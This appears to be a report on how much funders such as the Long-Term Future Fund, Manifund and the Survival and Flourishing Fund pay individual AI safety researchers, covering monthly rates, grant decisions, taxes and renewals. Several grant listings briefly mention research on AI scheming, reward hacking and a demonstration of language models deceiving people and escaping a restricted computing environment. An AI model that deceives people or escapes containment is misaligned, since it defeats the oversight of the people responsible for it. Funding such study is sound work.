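The first row is very uncertain. Its six stipends ranged from $1,902 to $15,000 a month. The lowest paid for Benedikt Hoeltgen to spend ten months with a research group at Oxford, and the highest went to an anonymous researcher with a strong track record. The others went to Shimi, Wentworth, James Bernardi and a pseudonymous researcher building an interpretability tool. Shimi had $60,000 for a year, found money tight, and received another $17,355 later in 2021, as Bergal and colleagues reported that December. If both grants covered the same twelve months, Shimi's rate rose from $5,000 to $6,446 a month.

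Bergal and colleagues' list for 2022 and early 2023 is a firmer basis for comparison. A few of its 35 stipends are hard to classify, such as Brian Porter's $60,000 for a year of "independent research and upskilling". The median stays at $5,000 if the four most doubtful are removed. The 35 don't include Vanessa Kosoy's half-stipend.

The median rose by a third from that list to the next, or by 28 percent after inflation. Most of the change was at the bottom of the range. In the earlier list, 16 of the 35 stipends were below $5,000 a month, compared with five of the 28 in the later one. The later list has hardly any awards like the earlier list's $16,600 to Gunnar Zarncke for a year-long project on human social instincts, or its $7,645 to an anonymous grantee for a year of research on the assumptions behind alignment work.

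The median for programme extensions, by contrast, fell from $8,000 a month, across seven grants, to $6,724. The combined median for research stipends and programme extensions rose from $6,138 in the first period to $6,667 in the second, an increase of about 4 percent after inflation. The safest conclusion is that very low stipends became rarer while typical pay stayed about the same.

Stipends of a year or longer also became less common. Twelve of the 35 earlier research stipends lasted at least a year, including a two-year grant of $209,501 to John Burden. Four of the 28 in the later list lasted exactly a year, and none lasted longer. The fund was short of money for much of 2023, and shorter grants would have let it support more people at once, but it did not give this as a reason.

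### The same researchers over time

Eight named researchers have a full-time grant of stated length in each of the last two lists. Comparing each person's two rates keeps changes in the mix of grantees from affecting the result. Some of these grants were programme extensions.

| Researcher | Earlier rate per month | Later rate per month |
|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | $15,000 | $16,667 |
| Lucius Bushnaq | $6,047 | $8,000 |
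| Logan Smith | $6,667 | $6,667 |
| Quentin Feuillade-Montixi | $8,000 | $7,193 |
| Samuel Brown | $7,846 | $6,858 |
| David Udell | $8,333 | $6,667 |
| Garrett Baker | $8,000 | $5,833 |
| Nicky Pochinkov | $8,333 | $5,975 |

Five of the eight researchers received less per month from their second grant, even before adjusting for inflation. Udell's support for a year fell from $100,000 to $80,000, and the $80,000 also had to cover compute. Smith received $40,000 every six months for two years, so inflation slowly reduced the value of the payments.

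The main exception is Wentworth, who received $35,000 from the fund in early 2021 to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many different minds, including trained AI models, tend to form the same concepts about the world. Four of the six fund managers gave the application the highest possible score. Evan Hubinger, who wrote the evaluation, thought researchers who had shown they could do good work should have "a sort of tenure" so they could pursue ideas others didn't find exciting.

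Later that year, on the fund's recommendation, a private donor paid $50,000 for six months of Wentworth's general research. The fund then paid $180,000 in September 2022 and $200,000 in January 2024, each for one year.

| Award | Amount | Months | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | $35,000 | Not stated | |
| Late 2021 | $50,000 | 6 | $8,333 |
| September 2022 | $180,000 | 12 | $15,000 |
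| January 2024 | $200,000 | 12 | $16,667 |

The monthly rate doubled from late 2021 to 2024, a rise of about 73 percent after inflation. Nearly all of the increase came in a single step in 2022, when the fund had much more money than before. The total grant amounts rose by more than the monthly rate because the grants also became longer.

Alexander Turner's grants grew similarly. The fund gave Turner $30,000 for a project in 2020 and the same amount for another in 2021. In April 2023 it approved $220,000 for a year of full-time research, though it had not yet paid the money when the report came out. This grant works out to $18,333 a month, the highest rate in any of these lists. Both researchers had long publication records by then, and very few other grantees received rates close to these.

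### Comparison with other pay

A rate of $6,667 a month is $80,000 a year. The middle half of research stipends ranged from about $71,000 to $96,000 a year, and the median would be about $85,000 in 2025 prices.

PhD students usually receive much less. The US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship paid $37,000 a year in 2025 and gave the university a separate allowance for tuition and fees. Stipends can be lower in other countries. An anonymous Oxford student whom the fund supported in 2021 was living on £15,000 a year (about $21,000 at the time). But a PhD student also gets supervision, a degree and several years of fairly secure funding, which a six-month stipend doesn't offer.

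Fellowships at AI companies now pay far more. Anthropic offered $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, to people joining its safety fellowship in May and July 2026. That is two and a half times the median stipend from 2023–24 and almost exactly what Wentworth, one of the fund's most experienced grantees, received in 2024. Fellows also get mentors and a separate compute budget. Such programmes are short, however, and most of those listed in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) run only once or twice a year, with brief application periods. One of them, a residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders, lasts between six weeks and six months.

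The fund's later grants may also have paid more. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* page lists a $45,000 award to Liam Patell in the second quarter of 2025 for three months of independent research on AI governance. That is $15,000 a month, more than twice the 2023–24 median for alignment. Neither count includes governance research, and a single grant is too little to establish a trend, but this one is a reason not to assume that $6,667 a month was still typical in 2025.

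Pay for research posts at universities and nonprofits varies too much to give one benchmark. In late 2021 the fund granted $250,000 to pay a software developer's salary for a year on a university professor's machine learning project. In the same round it gave Noemi Dreksler $99,551, or just under $50,000 a year, for two years of survey research for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit. Caleb Parikh thought in 2023 that the fund's grants were probably smaller than salaries at established AI safety organisations, and that some grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies.

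A salary of $80,000 is also worth more than a stipend of $80,000. The fund did not provide health insurance, an office or operational support, and grantees often spent part of their stipends on the costs of their work. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, estimated that self-employed people need 20 to 40 percent more than employees to cover insurance, payroll taxes, administration and similar costs. On that basis, the median stipend equaled a salary of roughly $57,000 to $67,000.

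Gaps between grants can reduce a researcher's income further. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the fund's median response time was 29 days. If a researcher finished a six-month, $40,000 grant, then applied for another and went unpaid for a month while waiting, their annual rate of pay would fall from $80,000 to about $69,000. Applying early could avoid the gap, but a rejection would leave the researcher with no income from the work.

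The comparison also does not account for location, since the payout reports rarely list where grantees live. An income of $80,000 is modest in Berkeley but high in many other places where grantees work. Tax rates and the tax treatment of grants also vary by location. A proper comparison would match each stipend with local salaries for people of similar experience. The fund had the details needed for this in its applications but did not publish them.

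## Who sets the amount, and what conditions come with it?

Applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund proposed the amount and length of their own grants. One of the fund's managers then investigated the application, and other managers could vote on it. The fund paid all, part or none of the amount requested.

### From request to payment

At the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the manager assigned to an application, called the principal investigator, weighed the project's likely benefits and harms against its cost and scored it from −5 to +5. A zero was supposed to mean that the grant would do no more good than burning the money. Other managers could add their own scores. According to the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, a grant went ahead if its average score passed a threshold, which was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and 2.9 by August 2023.

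Averaging scores helps projects that one person strongly supports, an effect the managers wanted. At a threshold of 2.9, scores of 5, 2 and 2 would pass, while three scores of 2.8 would fail. Zhang and colleagues describe a $99,330 grant for AI safety websites that the investigator strongly supported and two other managers doubted. The grant passed a vote, in line with the fund's habit of backing a project when one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral.

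Accounts differ on how many people usually scored an application. In Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, one answer gives the number as two or three. Another manager wrote that a single person evaluated the vast majority of grants and the chair then did a quick check. Perhaps the second and third scores were often cursory, since managers scored carefully only when a grant was close to the threshold.

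After the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund approves a grant, it sends the grant to reviewers who know charity law, and the grantee then signs paperwork with an administrator. According to ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, almost all approved grants pass the legal review. But the Long-Term Future Fund, which shares managers and a scoring system with ARM Fund, recommended $6.29 million between May 2023 and March 2024 and paid out $5.36 million, 15 percent less. Some of the difference may have been grants still waiting for payment.

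### How much to ask for

The investigator checked the applicant's budget, and the fund's chair and the head of EA Funds reviewed the amount. A common rule of thumb, especially for new grantees, was to offer about 70 percent of what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry where they planned to work. If the request was close to that figure, the fund paid the amount requested. If it was far off, the manager considered changing the amount, taking the applicant's track record into account.

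Suppose an applicant could earn $120,000 a year in industry. The rule gives $84,000, so a manager would probably accept a request for $80,000 and might reduce one for $130,000. The manager would be less likely to change a request for $40,000, because managers were more willing to lower an amount than to raise it. People who asked for little could therefore receive little even when the fund would have paid more, which may explain some of the very small stipends in its lists. *Things for grant applicants to remember about living expenses* warns that some people ask for too much and others are too frugal.

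The discount was a compromise, because much lower pay would have lost good researchers to companies, and the managers feared that full industry pay would attract people who mainly wanted money without supervision. At that discount, the median research stipend of $80,000 a year corresponds to an industry salary of about $114,000, and Alexander Turner's $220,000 to about $314,000. ARM Fund's *Alexander Turner* describes his stipend as high for the fund but justified by what he could earn in the private sector.

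Oliver Habryka put the extra costs of being self-employed at 20 to 40 percent. If managers added nothing for these costs, a grantee paid 70 percent of an industry salary was in effect earning 50 to 58 percent of it.

The rule caused the most argument when applied to graduate students, who earn far less than people in industry. Paying these students 70 percent of an industry salary would break with academic custom and attract attention. But paying them the usual academic rate would leave them worse off than other grantees, even if their work was more valuable. Zhang also pointed out that many of them didn't want to be professors and had gone to graduate school mainly for technical mentorship, so academic prestige mattered less to them than to a typical student. The managers disagreed about which principle should decide such cases, and some thought grantees and grantmakers should make equal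 financial sacrifices.

### Whether a higher bar meant smaller grants

Every score took cost into account, so an expensive project had to be more promising. If a grant cost several times as much as a borderline one, one manager would ask whether it was better than several borderline grants. In principle, a higher funding bar could reduce the size of grants as well as their number.

The fund's own illustrations suggest that the bar mostly affected who received money. In August 2023, its managers altered and blended real applications into fictional ones and sorted them by how much the fund would have to raise over six months before it could afford them. These are the full-time or apparently full-time research and retraining stipends related to alignment:

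| Money raised | Fictional stipend | Amount | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | One year for a theoretical computer science PhD graduate in a cheap area | $55,000 | $4,583 |
| $1 million | One year for a machine learning PhD graduate developing an interpretability method | $120,000 | $10,000 |
| $1 million | Four months for a physics PhD student moving into AI safety | $7,500 | $1,875 |
| $5 million | Nine months for a recent master's graduate working with a senior researcher | $75,000 | $8,333 |
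| $7.5 million | One year for a PhD graduate whose earlier study grant had produced little | $85,000 | $7,083 |
| $10 million | Six months for a junior software engineer continuing alignment research | $40,000 | $6,667 |

The bar at the time fell between the $1 million and $5 million levels. The monthly rates follow no clear order, and the most expensive stipend in the table is among those the fund would have kept when it had very little money. Six invented cases aren't conclusive, but the real grants fit the same pattern. Their median monthly rate was higher in 2023–24, when the bar peaked, than in the period before. Habryka considered lowering stipends generally after FTX collapsed, so that the field could cope better with sudden losses of funding, but remained undecided.

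The fund also paid part of a request when someone else had covered the rest. One biosecurity researcher applied for a year's stipend, found other funding for most of the year while the application was pending, and received the remaining $17,000 from the fund. Bergal and colleagues list a similar supplement of $44,552 for people working on alignment infrastructure, one of whom already had a three-month grant from Open Philanthropy.

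### What grantees agree to

Manifund requires recipients to accept its terms before it pays them. A July 2026 copy of Manifund's *Grant Agreement* limits the money to the project named in the agreement unless the charity behind the platform approves a change in advance. Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees* also requires the spending to serve charitable purposes. Under terms like these, a researcher funded for "independent interpretability research" can abandon a failed experiment and try another, but one funded for a particular experiment may need permission to switch.

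Grantees may also report on their progress. In one report to the Long-Term Future Fund, Gabriel Mukobi wrote that the grant had replaced part-time jobs and freed up time for research, and listed several publications and offers from four of six PhD programmes. Grantees could return unspent money if their plans changed, such as when they found a job, and some did, according to Zhang's Q&A.

Coefficient Giving is stricter with institutions. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* tells recipients of most grants to spend or formally commit the money by a set date and return the rest. They must request any extension at least a month before that date. These rules may not apply to stipends, because the funder has separate guidance for individuals, *Frequently Asked Questions (Individuals)*. Under its *Educational Scholarship Guidelines*, written when it was called Open Philanthropy, students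 who cut their hours without moving their graduation date normally return a proportional share of the grant. Students can usually delay or extend the grant by up to six months in total, and they must declare other awards above $1,000 for the same costs.

The Long-Term Future Fund sometimes paid for work after it was finished. Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas, for example, received equal retroactive payments for a study of proxy measures. Coefficient Giving's rules for institutions would not allow this, because they exclude expenses from before a grant's start date. Retroactive payment removes the funder's uncertainty about results, but only people who can afford to work unpaid can rely on it.

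A stipend could also come with a special condition. The fund may have required Cindy Wu to spend time on unpaid projects because Wu also planned to work at other organisations, and the fund didn't want to pay for time those organisations already covered.

### Tax and benefits

In the United States, fellowship money is tax-free only when it pays for a degree student's tuition and required course costs. An independent researcher therefore generally owes income tax on the whole stipend. If the stipend counts as self-employment income, the researcher also owes self-employment tax, which funds Social Security and Medicare. *Things for grant applicants to remember about living expenses* advises applicants to plan for these taxes, which may have to be paid every quarter.

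On $80,000 of self-employment income, this tax comes to about $11,300. An employee with the same salary would pay $6,120, and the employer would pay another $6,120. Becoming an institution's employee might not save a grantee money overall, because the employer's share would come out of the same grant. A commenter in the Long-Term Future Fund's public Q&A (2020) had calculated the difference and expected to be worse off as an employee, partly because self-employed Americans can claim a deduction for business income.

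Britain's tax exemption for scholarships covers only people in full-time education. A researcher who reports a stipend as self-employment income pays income tax and National Insurance, which helps fund state benefits. Self-employed people in Britain don't pay the employer's National Insurance contribution, contrary to the usual warning that they pay both halves. At 2025–26 rates, someone with £60,000 of self-employment income would pay about £2,460 in National Insurance. An employee earning the same amount would pay about £3,210, and their employer would also pay about £8,250.

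In both countries the tax can depend on whether the funder is paying for a service. A Long-Term Future Fund grantee in Brazil asked a tax lawyer, who concluded that the grant was not payment for services. The lawyer read the agreement as requiring the grantee to spend the money on research, but not to perform any service for the funder. Tax authorities elsewhere might disagree, so the wording of an agreement is worth checking before the first tax return.

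A stipend also lacks the usual job benefits, such as paid holiday, sick pay and employer pension contributions. In Britain the National Health Service covers medical care. Americans have to find their own health insurance, although those under 26 can usually stay on a parent's plan. Some researchers have joined virtual institutes, which can administer academic grants and act as their formal employer, giving them access to health cover or welfare benefits.

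### Renewals

Logan Smith received $40,000 every six months for two years through four separate grants. These were in effect instalments, but each depended on a new decision, so the money could have stopped at three points.

Smith's work changed considerably. One grant funded language-model tools to help alignment researchers with feedback and writing. By October 2023, the stated purpose was sparse autoencoders, a method for separating a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Smith and several collaborators published results that Zhang and colleagues considered among the more meaningful advances of 2023. A senior researcher who read a draft of Zhang's report objected that similar work by Anthropic was much more valuable because it provided stronger evidence. Short grants didn't prevent Smith from changing direction, and they gave the fund regular chances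 to ask whether the new direction was better.

Adam Gleave, one of the fund's managers, said in 2020 that the fund was happy to renew a grant if the person had made strong progress and working independently was still their best option. The bar for renewal was usually higher than for a first grant. The fund took chances on projects that would probably fail, so it had to be willing to stop funding them when they did. Most grants to individuals were for one-off projects or career changes, and the managers did not expect to renew them.

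Renewal also takes time. In September 2023 the fund's median response time was about a month, but the mean was about two months because some applicants waited much longer. Someone on six-month grants would have to apply for renewal well before producing most of the results the fund would judge them on.

### Short terms or long ones

Gleave thought that a short grant could make someone less risky to hire. Employers avoid promising but unpredictable candidates because firing people is bad for morale and internships take up supervisors' time. A few months of independent work gives such candidates work to show employers. Gleave was glad to fund them as a bridge to a job but did not want a large share of the field to work alone for years, since organisations offer structure and mentorship. Another manager wrote in 2023 that being an independent researcher "kinda sucks in a variety of ways".

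The fund's finances were another obstacle to long commitments. Its policy was to even out spending over months but not over years. If donations fell, it raised its standard for making grants instead of drawing on savings. A fund run this way can promise three years of pay only by leaving less money for future applicants.

Critics in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 Q&A argued that short grants undermined the purpose of funding independent research, because people who could not rely on further support would return to safer work at universities or established organisations. One commenter added that entry-level jobs in AI safety were so competitive that failing to get one was weak evidence about a person's ability. The founders of the first AI safety organisations had also managed without mentors in the field. Asya Bergal, another of the fund's managers, agreed that jobs were scarce and was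 keen to fund independent work for that reason. A third manager was "pretty worried" about sustainability and admitted that the fund had no great solution.

One manager, when asked what they would do with $1 billion, suggested giving at least $10 million each to the 20 people doing the best work on the long-term future. For some managers, a small budget seems to have been a bigger obstacle to long-term support than any objection in principle.

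Neither side offered data on what happened to people with short and long grants. The case for a short first grant is strong, because the funder knows little about the person and the person may not know whether they like the work. It weakens with each successful renewal. After three renewals, the funder learns little from another six-month grant that it wouldn't learn from a yearly report, while the researcher still has to plan around losing their income.

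### Why individuals take more legal work

When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, its head wrote that most of its grants were well within what its parent charity could do, but that grants to individuals were among the exceptions.

Charities have to spend their money on charitable purposes. A grantee organisation that is itself a charity has the same duty, and its board and accounts help to show that it complies. An individual has no such duty, board or accounts, so the funder must make sure that the work is charitable and the pay reasonable. The US tax authority also expects charities to record why they chose each individual and whether the person is related to their officers or major donors. These checks take about the same effort for a $10,000 stipend as for a far larger grant. They can also be delicate in a small field. One reader of the closure announcement expected many recipients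 to be friends or former colleagues of the grantmakers.

Stipends for open-ended research can be especially hard for a charity to approve, even though the freedom is useful to the researcher. Bergal and colleagues explain that in 2021 the managers held back from making one grant through the fund because its purpose was so general that it might have included work a charity could not pay for. They intended to make similar grants through the fund in future.

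A fiscal sponsor can take over much of this work. The sponsor Ashgro received Robert Miles's $121,575 grant for educational videos and other outreach, which included a $71,000 stipend for Miles. FAR AI, a research nonprofit, administered $40,000 for Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid to turn finished research into academic papers. In *Apply for funding*, Lightcone Commons offers to arrange sponsorship for individuals whose work it judges charitable. Other applicants can still receive money from funders on the platform who are not limited to charitable grants. Applicants in Russia and India will probably get nothing in either case, because the platform has found it almost impossible to send money there.

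## How many individuals are funded through Manifund?

Between April 2025 and June 2026, Manifund's regrantors funded about 13 individual alignment researchers by the strict count and 29 by the broad count, assuming one recipient per project. That is about 10 and 23 people a year, compared with 52 and 95 for the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023. The 29 recipients received about $408,000 in total, a fifth of what the regrantors gave away. Most of the rest went to organisations.

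### From proposal to payment

An applicant posts a public proposal on Manifund with a funding goal and a minimum. Regrantors and other donors can then offer money. The applicant receives it only if the offers reach the minimum, the applicant signs a grant agreement and Manifund approves the project.

Many Manifund proposals fail to get funded. *6 Month Stipend to Support a Transition to AI Governance Work* (Mutung'a, 2025) asked for $7,500, with a minimum of $500, and had received no offers with 15 days left.

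A regrantor can also approach someone directly. Donors give money to Manifund's parent charity, which divides it among the regrantors. In 2023, five regrantors had up to about $400,000 each and eleven had about $50,000. For 2025, Manifund gave each regrantor at least $100,000 and suggested grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for early-stage projects. Regrantors don't need anyone else's vote, though Manifund can veto a grant. The money can arrive within a week of their recommendation. Manifund generally doesn't let regrantors pay their own salaries.

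This arrangement suits individuals partly because many wealthy donors keep their charitable money in donor-advised funds, which usually pay only registered charities. An independent researcher would have to find a fiscal sponsor to receive money from such a fund. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* explains that the platform acts as the sponsor and handles the agreement and the transfer.

Regrantors often know the people they fund. In 2023 Adam Gleave gave $10,500 to a former mentee to write an introduction to singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn. These connections give regrantors knowledge that a fund's staff wouldn't have, but they put strangers at a disadvantage. Manifund's open call drew 150 projects that year, and Manifund noticed that regrantors generally preferred projects they had initiated.

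Manifund publishes every grant, along with the regrantor's name and reasons. People who need privacy have to apply elsewhere, so the regranting record is complete, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund leaves some grants unpublished.

### Regranting and the rest of the platform

The $5.1 million in regrants since 2023 came from 22 regrantors. The latest cycle ran for fifteen months, from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, and included 146 grants worth about $2.0 million.

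Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports a much larger total for the whole platform, about $5.9 million for 144 projects in calendar 2025. The number of projects is close to 146 only by coincidence, because 146 is a number of grants. A project with five regrantors appears five times in the regranting index. The figure of 234 grants sometimes given for 2025 is probably the number of separate grants across the whole platform.

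Most of the $5.9 million came from outside the regranting programme. From April to December 2025, regrantors gave about $1.14 million. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, gave another $1.75 million through its Manifund account. The remaining amount, about $3 million, came from other sources, including other donors and any regrants made before April.

The platform has since grown. It moved $7.05 million to about 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026, partly through new programmes that individuals can apply to:

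- **grantmaking.ai** gave $1 million to 33 projects out of 581 applications, an average of $30,303. Three Manifund regrantors were its first reviewers, according to *Find funding fast*.
- **The Falcon Fund**, led by the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch, has $500,000 for grants of mostly $25,000 to $150,000.

The counts below cover only regrants, so they miss individuals whose money came entirely from these programmes or from other donors.

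### Sorting the latest cycle

Merging grants to the same project reduces the 146 grants to 88 projects. The $6,667 threshold for research grants with no stated length still applies, but the titles are much shorter than the descriptions in the Long-Term Future Fund's reports, so the sorting needs two extra rules:

- A technical project about how AI models behave, or how to test and control them, counts as alignment research.
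- If the title and the regrantors' comments mention no organisation, the project counts as one person.

| Group | Projects | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict count | 13 | $302,500 | 15% |
| Broad count only | 16 | $105,000 | 5% |
| Outside both | 59 | $1,574,000 | 79% |

The amounts are approximate because Manifund rounds most grants in its index to the nearest thousand dollars. These are the 13 projects in the strict count:

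| Project | Amount | First grant |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal research and interventions | $80,000 | June 2025 |
| Evaluating Model Attack Selection and Offensive Cyber Horizons | $41,000 | January 2026 |
| Synthesizing Standalone World-Models | $40,000 | November 2025 |
| Isolating CBRN Knowledge in LLMs for Safety | $29,000 | December 2025 |
| Fund thebes' model tinkering | $20,500 | November 2025 |
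| Bayesian modelling of LLM capabilities from evals | $19,000 | April 2025 |
| MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning | $19,000 | May 2026 |
| Systems that "give a damn" | $12,000 | August 2025 |
| Virtue-Ethical Rationality and Training Dynamics | $10,000 | May 2025 |
| Technical framework for human control of agentic AI systems | $10,000 | April 2025 |
| Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions | $8,000 | March 2026 |
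| Φ-Arena and adversarial multi-agent VLA interpretability | $7,000 | May 2026 |
| Awareness-conditioned emergent misalignment | $7,000 | May 2026 |

Six of these are doubtful. The grant for the acausal project, about agents that take each other's decisions into account without causal contact, went to a team of unstated size. It counts once here, like Alexander Turner's team in the Long-Term Future Fund's records. The MATS project's money may have been for computing rather than pay. The title "Systems that 'give a damn'" is vague, and the human control framework could be governance work. The two $7,000 grants are so close to the threshold that rounding could affect whether they qualify.

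Four other projects could be added. Three are research grants of $5,000 or $6,000, which might have paid a frugal researcher for a month. The fourth is the $38,000 for "General Career Support", which is in neither count because its title doesn't include a field. The strict count could therefore plausibly range from 7 to 17. A project with two paid researchers would raise it, and any recipient who did the work as an enrolled student would move to the broad count.

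The 16 projects that appear only in the broad count are mostly small. Nine are research projects below the threshold, such as a $3,000 demonstration of language models deceiving people and escaping a restricted computing environment. Four were for travel or for presenting work at a conference, including $502 for Sarah Sun to travel from China to a conference on AI control. The other three were for a career transition and two research software projects, one of which was TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability package.

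### How much each person received

The median grant total in the strict count was $19,000, less than half the Long-Term Future Fund's median of $40,000 for a research stipend. Leaving out the acausal team lowers the strict-count median to $15,500. Across all 29 projects in the broad count, the median was $7,000. Recipients may have received more than these amounts, since other donors can add to the same project.

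Only two of the 29 titles include a length, and both are for three months:

| Grant | Amount | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Career transition into AI safety research and software engineering | $32,000 | $10,667 |
| Full-time software work on Inspect, a tool for testing AI models | about $20,000 | about $6,667 |

The first rate is close to what the Long-Term Future Fund paid Philip Quirke to retrain, and the second matches that fund's median for research stipends. Two grants are too few to show what Manifund recipients typically earn, but they suggest that the low totals reflect short or partial support more than low monthly pay.

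Two older grants are consistent with this. In 2023, Joel Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness, or about $6,200 a month. Neither count includes consciousness research, but the rate is still a useful comparison. The same year, Abramovitch gave Joseph Bloom $25,000 for independent interpretability research. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that this grant enabled six months of work, which would be $4,167 a month. Another donor, Dylan Mavrides, also gave Bloom $25,000, so the rate was $8,333 a month if both gifts covered the same six months.

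At $6,667 a month, the $302,500 in the strict count would pay for about 45 months of research, or 3.8 person-years. This assumes all the money went to pay, so the real figure is probably lower.

### Which regrantors fund individuals

The number of individuals depends heavily on who holds the budgets. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, made 38 of the 146 grants, none larger than $20,000, and paid for all four of the trips and presentations in the broad count. Becker made fewer and larger grants. The exact amounts on Manifund's *Joel Becker* page add up to about $350,000 since mid-2025. Of this, $128,500 (37 percent) went to four projects that appear to have supported individuals:

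- $41,000 for the research on attack selection and offensive cyber capabilities
- $38,000 for general career support
- $32,000 for the three-month career transition
- $17,500 for thebes

Marius Hobbhahn had planned to use a regranting budget to fund individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. In December 2025, Hobbhahn instead gave $25,000, about half of what remained, to Lightcone Infrastructure. Hobbhahn acknowledged that the budget wasn't meant for this kind of grant, but thought Lighthaven, the organisation's venue, was worth supporting.

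### Grants to organisations

The largest recipients in the cycle were organisations and a film project:

| Recipient | Amount | Regrantors |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, which studies the transition to superintelligent AI | $365,000 | 5 |
| Lyptus Research, an early-stage safety group in Sydney | $150,000 | 1 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong | $135,000 | 4 |
| Apart Research | $115,000 | 4 |
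| A feature film about humans gradually losing power to AI | $100,000 | 2 |
| AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers | $97,000 | 4 |

Forethought received more than the 13 projects in the strict count combined. More than half of that money came from the regrantor Neel Nanda, who had asked Forethought to apply and gave it $200,000.

Only six of the 146 grants exceeded $50,000, but they made up a third of the money, and none went to an individual alignment researcher. These grants seem inconsistent with Manifund's advice to regrantors, which was that good grants are often small, fast and within their personal networks, and that any organisation that had already raised more than $1 million should be known to larger funders. Manifund was also less excited about Evan Hubinger's grant to MATS than about grants to the people he mentored there.

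The regrantors had reasons for these choices. Alexandra Bates thought Forethought was at least somewhat short of money, and Lauren Mangla thought Lightcone had more trouble than most in raising money from the usual funders. A regrantor with a full-time job also has limited time to find and assess people, and one grant of $200,000 takes much less work than ten of $20,000.

### Earlier years

In its review of 2023, Manifund reports 54 grants totaling $2.01 million. About $95,000 of that came from donors who weren't regrantors. Manifund also sent $45,000 to 34 projects through impact certificates, which are shares in a project that pay out if the project later wins a prize.

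The best available total for 2024 comes from the parent charity's tax return. Grantable's *Manifold for Charity Inc* summarises it as $1.6 million in 24 grants, 16.4 percent less money than in 2023. This grant count is not comparable with Manifund's own counts. Grantable reports it as a 380 percent increase, which implies that the 2023 return listed only five grants.

The dollar totals also differ. The 16.4 percent fall implies that the charity gave about $1.9 million in 2023, but Manifund's *5 homegrown EA projects, seeking small donors* puts that year's disbursements at about $2.6 million. The higher figure may include running costs or donations made through Manifold Markets, a related prediction site whose users could give to charities of their choice.

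The regranting programme's $5.1 million total includes $2.0 million for the latest cycle and $1.92 million for 2023, which leaves roughly $1.2 million for the months in between.

| Period | Given by regrantors |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.92 million |
| January 2024 to March 2025 | about $1.2 million |
| April 2025 to June 2026 | about $2.0 million |

The first two periods together had 185 grants.

### Whether the share going to individuals changed

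Manifund classified 27 of the projects it funded in 2023 as technical AI safety and gave them $1.57 million. At least $925,000 of that was clearly not for individuals' pay:

- $400,000 for computing and other expenses on MATS projects mentored by Ethan Perez
- $335,000 for Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming
- $190,000 for MATS itself

The other 24 projects shared about $645,000. If all 24 supported individuals or small independent teams, those recipients got 32 percent of the year's grant money.

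The lower limit comes from the recipients Manifund has described. Bloom's $50,000 and the $10,500 for singular learning theory clearly count as grants to individuals. The $143,200 that four regrantors gave Jesse Hoogland's team arguably counts too. Richardson explains in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that the grant was to find out whether a new approach to interpretability was worth pursuing, and that the team founded an organisation, Timaeus, only afterwards. These three grants make up 10 percent of the 2023 total.

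The latest cycle's 21 percent is near the middle of that range, so the share could have risen or fallen since 2023. The 2024 tax summary has no breakdown that would help determine which.

Within the latest cycle, however, the share fell by half:

| Period | To individuals, broad count | All regrants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to December 2025 | $301,000 | $1,138,000 | 26% |
| January to June 2026 | $106,500 | $843,000 | 13% |

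Forethought's grants, all from February 2026, account for most of the drop. Without them, the share for 2026 would be 22 percent. So one or two regrantors can change the result for a given half-year.

The next cycle may have more small grants. If Manifund raises $2 million, it would like to give regranting budgets of $50,000 each to a long list of candidates named in its *Who we'd like as regrantors*. One candidate, Gleave, previously funded career transitions and travel for young researchers. A regrantor with $50,000 could not make a grant as large as Nanda's to Forethought, although several could still pool their money to fund one organisation.

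## How much reached individuals through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons?

By the strict count, Lightspeed Grants recommended about $1.74 million for 20 individual alignment researchers in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has the same main funder, Jaan Tallinn, and a larger budget, but in 2025 it recommended $690,000 for three such researchers. Lightcone Commons, which accepts applications from individuals, decided its first grants in autumn 2026. If its grants resembled those of the other two, a round of the planned size would support between two and about 40 individual researchers.

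| Round | Recommended | Strict count | Broad count | To the strict count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | $9.62 million | 20 | 23 | $1,738,200 | 18% |
| SFF, second half of 2023 | $9.16 million | 0 | 0 | $0 | 0% |
| SFF, 2025 | $34.33 million | 3 | 3 | $690,000 | 2% |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to distribute $19.86 million in its 2024 round, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). That total doesn't show how much went to individuals.

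### How the S-process divides the money

The S in "S-process" stands for simulation. Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant, showing how valuable the next dollar would be at every level of funding. Funders draw similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much they value letting each one direct another dollar. In the version the Survival and Flourishing Fund described in 2023, the software then takes the evaluators in turn, each time giving some of that evaluator's money to the applicant where the evaluator thinks it would do the most good.

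Suppose that two funders, Maria and Omar, have $120,000 and $60,000. Maria wants one evaluator, Priya, to direct the first $80,000 and another, Tom, to direct the remaining $40,000. Omar leaves everything to Tom. Priya therefore has $80,000 to direct and Tom has $100,000. The applicants are a researcher who wants a stipend, a workshop and an institute. The evaluators score each successive $20,000 as follows:

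| Applicant | Priya's scores | Tom's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | 10, 8, 2, 1, 0 | 3, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
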